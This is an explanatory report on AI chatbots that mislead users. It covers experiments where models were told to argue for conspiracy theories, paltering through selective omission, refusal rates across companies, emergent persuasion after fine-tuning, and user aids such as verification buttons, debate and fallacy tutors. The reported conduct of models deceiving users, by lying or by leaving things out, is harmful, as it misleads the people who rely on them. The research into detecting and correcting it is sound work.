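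A model arguing for a hoax, as in the moon example, can choose its facts from everything it has learned, whereas these models were given a short list of facts from both sides and mostly used all of it. Developers may therefore be able to prevent the worst omissions by supplying facts on both sides, although a model that has to win an argument may leave out more facts than a model that has to write a summary.

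More reasoning does not reliably reduce distortion. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that prompting models to reason step by step increased paltering and empty rhetoric. In the tests by Giannouris and colleagues, reasoning raised the average of the five distortion scores from 0.064 to 0.114 for DeepSeek v4, but lowered it from 0.078 to 0.067 for Qwen3 32B. *Machine Bullshit* also links training on human feedback to more frequent and more harmful paltering. This may be because people approve answers without noticing what they leave out.

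### Newer models that refuse, and others that comply

The fourth conspiracy experiment tested models current in early 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused when told to argue for the theories, and belief in them fell by 14 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 complied.

GPT-5.2 did this even though its instructions allowed lying. A company can therefore train a model to protect users even from an operator who leaves out the truth instruction. But if one company's model refuses, the operator can switch to another's.

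Kowal, who studies these refusals with colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI, found a similar split between companies in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026). The paper measured whether a model tries to persuade when told to, not whether it succeeds. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for conspiracy theories, or for undermining human control of AI, in 15% to 20% of cases, while earlier models from the same companies had hardly ever refused. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, and on plainly harmful subjects it was much more compliant than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a safeguard that worked in one version of a model may be weaker in the next.

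Freely available models offer even less protection. In *Reproducing FAR.AI's study on LLMs*, Begmuratov gave four of them 100 statements promoting conspiracy theories, and they argued for 85% to 100% of the statements. He also found that the safety training of small models was less effective in Uzbek, which has comparatively little text online.

An operator can unintentionally make a model more likely to argue for false claims. In *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), researchers trained a small Qwen model on examples of harmless persuasion and then tested it without telling it to persuade. It argued for conspiracy theories in 23% of cases before the training and 59% afterwards. Developers who train a small model to be more persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with Llama, should therefore test it again on false claims before they release it.

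Refusal also has a drawback, because some conspiracies were real, such as the Watergate cover-up and the tobacco companies' efforts to hide the dangers of smoking. A model that refused to argue for anything resembling a conspiracy theory might have dismissed both before the evidence became public. It would be better to refuse because the evidence is against a theory than because it resembles a conspiracy theory.

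### What the companies' rules require

Some of the rules that AI companies publish for their models go further than the truth instruction. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) forbids paltering as well as lying, since it says Claude must not create false impressions, including through "technically true statements" and "selective emphasis".

The rules make an exception when both sides know that Claude is not giving its own view, for example when a user asks for a persuasive essay, a list of counterarguments, or the best case that the moon landings were fake. Someone who starts a conversation with a campaign's chatbot may not realize that it is not giving its own view, and Anthropic does not allow operators to have Claude give users false information that could deceive them.

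Participants in the conspiracy experiments had not asked anyone to mislead them, so the exception for persuasive essays would not apply, yet Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the researchers' instructions. This was possibly because the instructions, at least in the first experiments, described the conversation as a study of persuasion. Anthropic says that creating deceptive scenarios for genuine safety testing may be acceptable. If so, a dishonest operator could use the same description.

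The Model Spec is OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, models should avoid steering users to serve an agenda, but developers and users can override most of the guidelines. The commentary *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* says that the rule against lying is at the user level, one of the lower levels of authority, and that the spec also bans targeted manipulation of political views.

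Anthropic's written rules give an operator less room to order a deception than OpenAI's do, but in the experiment OpenAI's model refused and Anthropic's complied. An operator choosing a model should test it on the kind of false argument that matters for the chatbot, because the written rules did not predict these models' behavior.

### Sharing and correction afterwards

The researchers also asked participants to write mock social media posts about their theory. Talking to the chatbot that argued against the theory made the posts' overall message considerably more accurate, while the chatbot that argued for it had little effect. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, since spreading a false story can harm their reputation. Because the posts were only an exercise, the result is weak evidence of what people would share with friends.

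Correction worked well. In the first three experiments, everyone whose chatbot had argued for a theory read a notice that the chatbot might have misled them, and answered questions to confirm they had understood. They then talked to a second chatbot, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and instructions to refute each false claim in detail. Most ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start of the experiment.

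Few ordinary users would receive such a thorough correction. It came immediately from the people who had arranged the deception, and it addressed the exact claims participants had read. Some participants may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. A company that found a false claim in its chatbot's replies could send a similar correction to the users who had read it, if it kept the conversations and could contact them. By then, some users might have forgotten where they had read the claim but still believe it.

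### Errors that the model believes

The researchers concluded that GPT-4o must have been able to recognise most false claims, because it could avoid them when told to. This is plausible for famous conspiracy theories, because a model's training text contains many detailed rebuttals of them. It is less plausible for ordinary popular errors that the model has learned as facts.

Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims. It recognises k of the false ones as false and believes the other u. If the truth instruction removes a share e of the false claims it recognises, the number left is:

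false claims left = u + k × (1 − e)

Suppose the instruction removes 90% of the false claims that a chatbot recognises as false. A chatbot promoting a conspiracy theory might make 20 false claims and recognise 18 of them. The instruction would leave about four, a reduction of 81%. A chatbot arguing about hospital waiting lists might make only five false claims and recognise one. The instruction would again leave about four, a reduction of only 18%. The instruction can therefore look very effective in a test with deliberate lies but do little about honest mistakes.

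The chatbots in Lin and colleagues' election experiments made inaccurate claims despite instructions to be truthful. If gaps in their training text caused these errors, telling them more firmly to be honest would not have helped.

Recent events pose a similar problem, because a model may have learned nothing about them. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that researchers from Cornell, MIT and Carnegie Mellon showed that chatbots can counter emerging conspiracy theories. This is good evidence that a chatbot can argue against a new theory without years of published rebuttals, but it doesn't show that a chatbot arguing for one would recognise its own false claims. Full Fact found that several models repeated new rumours until a fact-check appeared.

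A model can also change what it treats as true during a conversation. In the UNESCO climate tests, models gave way when users objected. A model that does this could then use the user's false claim in its next argument without detecting that it had broken the instruction to argue truthfully.

Refusals are even less likely to carry over to other topics. Companies have reason to train their models not to promote conspiracy theories about terrorist attacks, but no similar reason to make them refuse to discuss colds or university fees. They also shouldn't do so, because people can reasonably argue for either side of the fees dispute. If a chatbot refused to defend fees because one popular argument for them contains a false figure, it would also withhold the sound arguments.

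The truth instruction suits these disputes better because it restricts the chatbot's claims without changing its position. A chatbot that encourages children to wear hats could still give that advice without the false figure about body heat, if the model can identify the figure as false. If it can't, the developer has to supply the correct information, either in the instructions or through a search, as with PersuaBot.

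## Trials of help for the user: verification tools, opposing arguments and warnings

Some false claims will get past all of a developer's checks. Users can still catch them by looking them up, hearing the other side or recognising bad reasoning, and researchers have tested tools for all three. Several help the people who use them, but many people don't, and they have little reason to start when a popular falsehood already sounds familiar.

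### A button for checking the answer

*Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar) reports an experiment with 477 people who thought they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and got false information back. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) gives an example in which the assistant claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

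The assistant used a more conversational style with some participants than with others. The researchers also assigned each participant to one of four versions of the page:

- no way to check the answer;
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong;
- a button that participants could click to check whether evidence supported the answer;
- the same kind of button, which participants had to click before they could continue.

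Participants had more trust in the more conversational assistant, although it was also giving them false information. Liao and Sundar think a chatty style stops people from remembering the weaknesses they normally associate with machines, such as a lack of judgement.

Trust fell only among people who clicked a button; the warning icon alone did not reduce it. When clicking was optional, nearly half of the participants clicked, and they may have been more suspicious to begin with. The compulsory button is a fairer test of whether checking reduces trust, because it included people who would not have chosen to check.

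More than half of the participants didn't click the optional button, so they left without a correction. The experiment also used only false answers, so it can't show whether checking makes people trust true answers more or just makes them suspicious of every answer.

### Who checks, and what they find

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded whether and how people check a chatbot's answers when they are free to choose. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. The chatbot answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could search the web or open any site, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

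Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, 63 for none, and the other 54 for some. People who trusted chatbots checked less, and people checked more when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to how much they checked.

Checking the web did not clearly help, since people who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions on which websites give conflicting information, so searching would probably help more with easier questions. People who consulted other AI tools did better, but they chose to use them and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

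The chatbot's answers contained working links, but these made up only 1% of the ordinary pages that participants opened. Most people who wanted to check an answer ran their own search.

Half of the participants had a warm version of the chatbot, which used emojis and began with "Amazing question!" When the answer was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with it. For example, a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would rise to about 67% with the warm one. The warm style had no clear effect on how many answers participants got right, which weakens this evidence. Still, the finding fits Liao and Sundar's result and suggests that making the chatbot less chatty could help without requiring any effort from the user.

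People may also check less than they say. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. Only 39 said they never verified answers, and 14 said they always did. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, almost a third of participants never opened an ordinary web page, although accurate answers earned a small bonus. The two results are not directly comparable, because someone who doesn't check the answers to six quiz questions may still look up a medical claim.

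### Warnings, source links and confidence labels

A warning helps only if it makes people check. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues asked 1,417 people in Germany which AI answers about the 2024 European elections they would verify. Neither a notice advising people to verify nor a list of sources made them significantly more likely to do so. Highly credible sources made them less likely to verify.

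People were more likely to verify an answer if they already doubted it. This is a serious problem with popular falsehoods, because someone who has heard since childhood that cold air causes colds doesn't doubt it, and a general notice like the one Argu-Bot's users saw is unlikely to make them check.

Citing a respected source also reassures people who never open it. Warren and colleagues point out that chatbots sometimes misrepresent a page or cite one that does not exist. People could therefore scrutinize a false claim less when it cites a well-known newspaper than when it cites no source.

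A confidence label can be more specific than a general warning, but people disagree about what it means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage to be the probability that the answer was correct, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already verified the answer. If an argument with 20 claims is labeled 85%, a reader who takes the label as the share that is accurate would conclude that three claims are false, while a reader who takes it as the probability that the answer is correct could still think all 20 are true.

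The label may also reassure users about a false claim, because a model that has learned a myth as fact may report high confidence in it.

Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American chatbot users one example conversation each, about gardening, mathematics or medicine, in which the chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. Some participants also saw a confidence label (high or low), a confidence figure (85% or 30%) or source icons, while a comparison group saw none of these. The labels, figures and icons slightly changed participants' initial judgement of the chatbot, but the difference disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct. That initial judgement matters more outside an experiment, where nobody reveals the correct answer. Participants were sceptical of the medical answers whichever label they saw.

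Warnings can also make people reject true claims. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims, 95 of them true, and a general warning makes a user 10 percentage points less likely to believe each one. On average, the user will reject 9.5 more true claims and only 0.5 more false ones. To make the user's beliefs more accurate overall, a warning has to reduce belief in false claims much more than belief in true ones.

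Several studies suggest that the danger is real:

- Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people rely less on wrong answers, but also made them reject more correct ones.
- PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* reports that AI fact-checks sometimes lowered trust in true headlines and increased belief in dubious ones.
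- Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Decreases Believability*, found that people were already slightly more inclined to judge online news false than true. They warn that badly designed lessons about AI could further reduce belief in genuine news.

Giving people evidence may work better than telling them to be careful. Smith School of Business' *Can this new way to fight misinformation work?* describes experiments in which more than 1,000 people judged 22 true and false news claims. Some also received evidence from PolitiFact to weigh for themselves. When that evidence was clear and relevant, they were six to seven percentage points better at telling true claims from false ones, and their judgement of both kinds improved. However, someone first had to find and select the evidence.

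### How an opposing argument could expose a false one

A second arguer could give the user the evidence that the chatbot left out. In the moon-landing example, a chatbot raised the odds of a hoax from 1:1 to 27:1 by mentioning the black sky, the rippled flag and the missing tapes. An opponent who explained the sky and the flag would remove two of the three factors, leaving odds of 3:1, or a probability of 75%. If the opponent then mentioned the laser reflectors, which are 50 times as likely if the landing was real, the odds would fall to 3:50, or a probability of about 6%.

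The user does not have to know about reflectors or guess what the chatbot has left out, because an opponent trying to win has a reason to point it out. This works only if the true side has better evidence and the user can recognise it as better.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested the idea under conditions that favoured the truth. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. A judge who had not read the story then chose between them. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, which argued for the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Debates and consultations had the same word limit.

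The models could quote from the story, and software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. A judge could therefore see when a model had invented a quotation.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. Their 68 judges already had strong opinions. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of them. GPT-4o argued both sides with access to scientific sources, and the judges could ask questions between rounds.

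| Correct answers | Without help | After a single adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues, human judges | 61% to 63% | 60% | 70% |

Debate worked better than the single adviser in all three comparisons. In Rahman and colleagues' study, its advantage was 15 points for judges with mainstream views and about five points for sceptical judges, though the five-point difference could be due to chance. Judges with mainstream views also switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often, in 9% of debates compared with 23% of sessions with a single adviser.

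The single adviser's average hides a large difference between its honest and dishonest sessions. Rahman and colleagues' detailed results imply that judges were right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. If h is the share of sessions in which the adviser argues for the truth, then:

accuracy with a single adviser = 84% × h + 37% × (1 − h)

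This equals the 70% accuracy of debate when h is about 0.7, so a user whose assistant is right 95% of the time would do better to ask the assistant than to watch a debate, assuming that people respond to it as they did to the adviser. Debate is most useful with a campaign's chatbot, because the operator chooses the side and the user cannot know h.

Khan and colleagues also made their models more persuasive by picking the highest-scoring of up to 16 draft replies, much as Hackenburg and colleagues did. In tests with AI models as judges, the judges made more wrong decisions when a single adviser was more persuasive. But when two equally skilled models debated each other, greater persuasiveness made the judges more accurate, because it helped the debater with the correct answer more.

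### When both sides repeat the same mistake

A debate may not correct a popular falsehood if neither side disputes it. Suppose two chatbots debate whether children should have to wear hats in winter. One says they should, because half of the body's heat escapes through the head. The other accepts the figure but replies that children lose their hats and that parents should decide. A user who sees both sides accept this false figure may become more certain of it.

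If one model argues both sides, as GPT-4o did in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, both sides could easily contain the same mistake. The scientific sources used in that experiment reduced the risk. Using models from two companies would not remove it, because different models often make the same mistakes.

The developer could instead make the false premise the subject of the debate. If the question is whether half of the body's heat escapes through the head, one model has to argue that it doesn't, even if it learned the figure as a fact. The model still needs a search or a document to find good evidence for its side. Somebody also has to recognize that the premise is worth debating, which is difficult when everyone involved believes it.

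The judge may share the mistake too. When Rahman and colleagues' judges started out wrong, they changed to the right answer in 75% of sessions where the single adviser argued for it, but in only 19% of sessions where the adviser argued for their mistake.

Debate also has less to offer on questions of value, such as who should pay for universities.

### Lessons in spotting bad reasoning

An opponent has to answer each argument separately, but if people could learn to recognise bad reasoning themselves, one lesson might protect them in many conversations.

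Musi, Carmi and colleagues (2023), in *Developing Misinformation Immunity*, built two chatbots that teach users to recognise fallacies, which are arguments that seem sound but are not. One chatbot is for the general public and the other is for people who produce news. The fallacies include cherry-picking evidence, drawing a false analogy and generalising from too few cases. Users learn which questions to ask about a news story, but the chatbots do not tell them whether it is true. This training could help users notice paltering.

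People who tried the chatbots felt that their critical thinking had improved, but this does not show that they got better at spotting fallacies. Musi and colleagues argue that asking people to rate news as true or false would not measure that skill either. Someone might learn to distrust claims about causes and still believe a false one because they have seen no evidence against it.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, describe a more elaborate tutor, LFTutor, which teaches by asking questions in the manner of Socrates. In one of their examples, the student believes that a politician is unfit for office because his friend was involved in scandals. The tutor looks for the conclusion (he is unfit), the evidence (the friend's scandals) and the assumption connecting them (a friend's scandals show that the politician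 is incompetent). It then prepares each reply in four steps:

1. It compares the student's latest argument with a list of points they have already discussed. If the student has only repeated an old example or assumption, it asks for a new one.
2. It decides whether the student wants an explanation, has given no evidence, has left out the connecting assumption, or has made a complete argument with a flaw.
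3. It chooses a matching response, which is to explain, ask for evidence, question the assumption or refute the argument.
4. It writes the reply, and another model checks that the reply follows the chosen approach.

The structure is there because ordinary models make poor tutors. In a pilot study with GPT-4o playing both teacher and student, 53% of the conversations contained no explicit challenge to the student's reasoning. In 60%, the teacher repeated what the student had said without adding anything.

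LFTutor did better than unmodified models in conversations with simulated students, and 20 people who tried it also rated it higher. These results concern the quality of the teaching and don't show whether students later recognised a fallacy without the tutor.

Even someone who could spot every fallacy would accept a valid argument with a false premise, such as the argument that an oak already struck by lightning is safe to shelter under because lightning never strikes the same place twice. Lessons can also make people too suspicious. Musi and colleagues cite a study of 1,777 people who played *Go Viral!*, a game about misinformation, and were more sceptical of both real and fake news straight afterwards.

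Correcting people's mistakes does not necessarily teach them to spot new ones. In a month-long study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked 67 people to judge whether news items were real or fake. The participants discussed some items with a chatbot and judged others alone. They did 21% better with the chatbot's help, but their unaided performance on new items was 15.3% worse by the fourth week than at the start.

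The researchers tested the chatbot's verdicts beforehand and removed the six of 55 items it got wrong, so the 21% improvement came from an unusually reliable assistant. The decline suggests that people may come to depend on such help. But all the participants used the chatbot, so boredom or less effort towards the end of the month may explain some of the decline.

### Users who reject the correction

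Some participants in the experiment that used GPT-4 Turbo to reduce belief in conspiracy theories resisted the chatbot, and this resistance was especially important among those most committed to their theory. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) describes an analysis, led by Brown, of the experiment's transcripts.

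Some of these people attacked the chatbot's character instead of disputing its evidence. They called it gullible for trusting official sources, or naive about how the world works. One wrote, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Others said that liberals program all chatbots, or refused to argue with a computer.

Adding more facts may not help users who have already decided that the chatbot can't judge facts. They might object to a second chatbot in a debate for the same reason. A warm style could make some users less aware that they are talking to a machine, but it would also make them more likely to accept the chatbot's mistakes.

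Wardle and colleagues worry that a failed correction could strengthen the original belief or make people distrust chatbots in general. The transcripts show how people resisted, but they are not evidence that either effect occurred.

### What each measure asks of the user

A tool's benefit depends on how many people use it as well as how well it works:

share of users corrected = share who use the tool × share of those users it corrects

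If 45% of users click a button and it corrects 80% of them, it corrects 36% of all users. A weaker tool that reached everyone and corrected 40% would do slightly more good. The measures differ greatly in how much effort they require:

| Measure | What the user has to do | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Less chatty style | Nothing | Any claim that is convincing in plain language |
| General warning | Read it and guess which claims to check | Claims that sound familiar |
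| Confidence label | Understand what the label means | Myths the model has learned as facts |
| Source link | Open the page and compare it with the claim | Myths that the source repeats |
| Button for checking | Click it and believe the result | Myths that the checker shares |
| Debate | Follow both sides and decide who is right | Premises that neither side disputes |
| Lesson on fallacies | Take the lesson and remember it later | False premises in valid arguments |

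Each session in Rahman and colleagues' experiment took about 11 minutes. Debating all 12 claims in a conversation one at a time would take more than two hours, so debate makes sense only for a claim that an important decision depends on. Every user has to click a compulsory button, but a user who has to click it for every claim will probably start clicking without reading the result.

Developers can save users some work by showing the relevant passage from a source beside the claim it is cited for. Several of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted this. Users would not have to open another page and search for the passage, and they could see at once if it differed from the claim.
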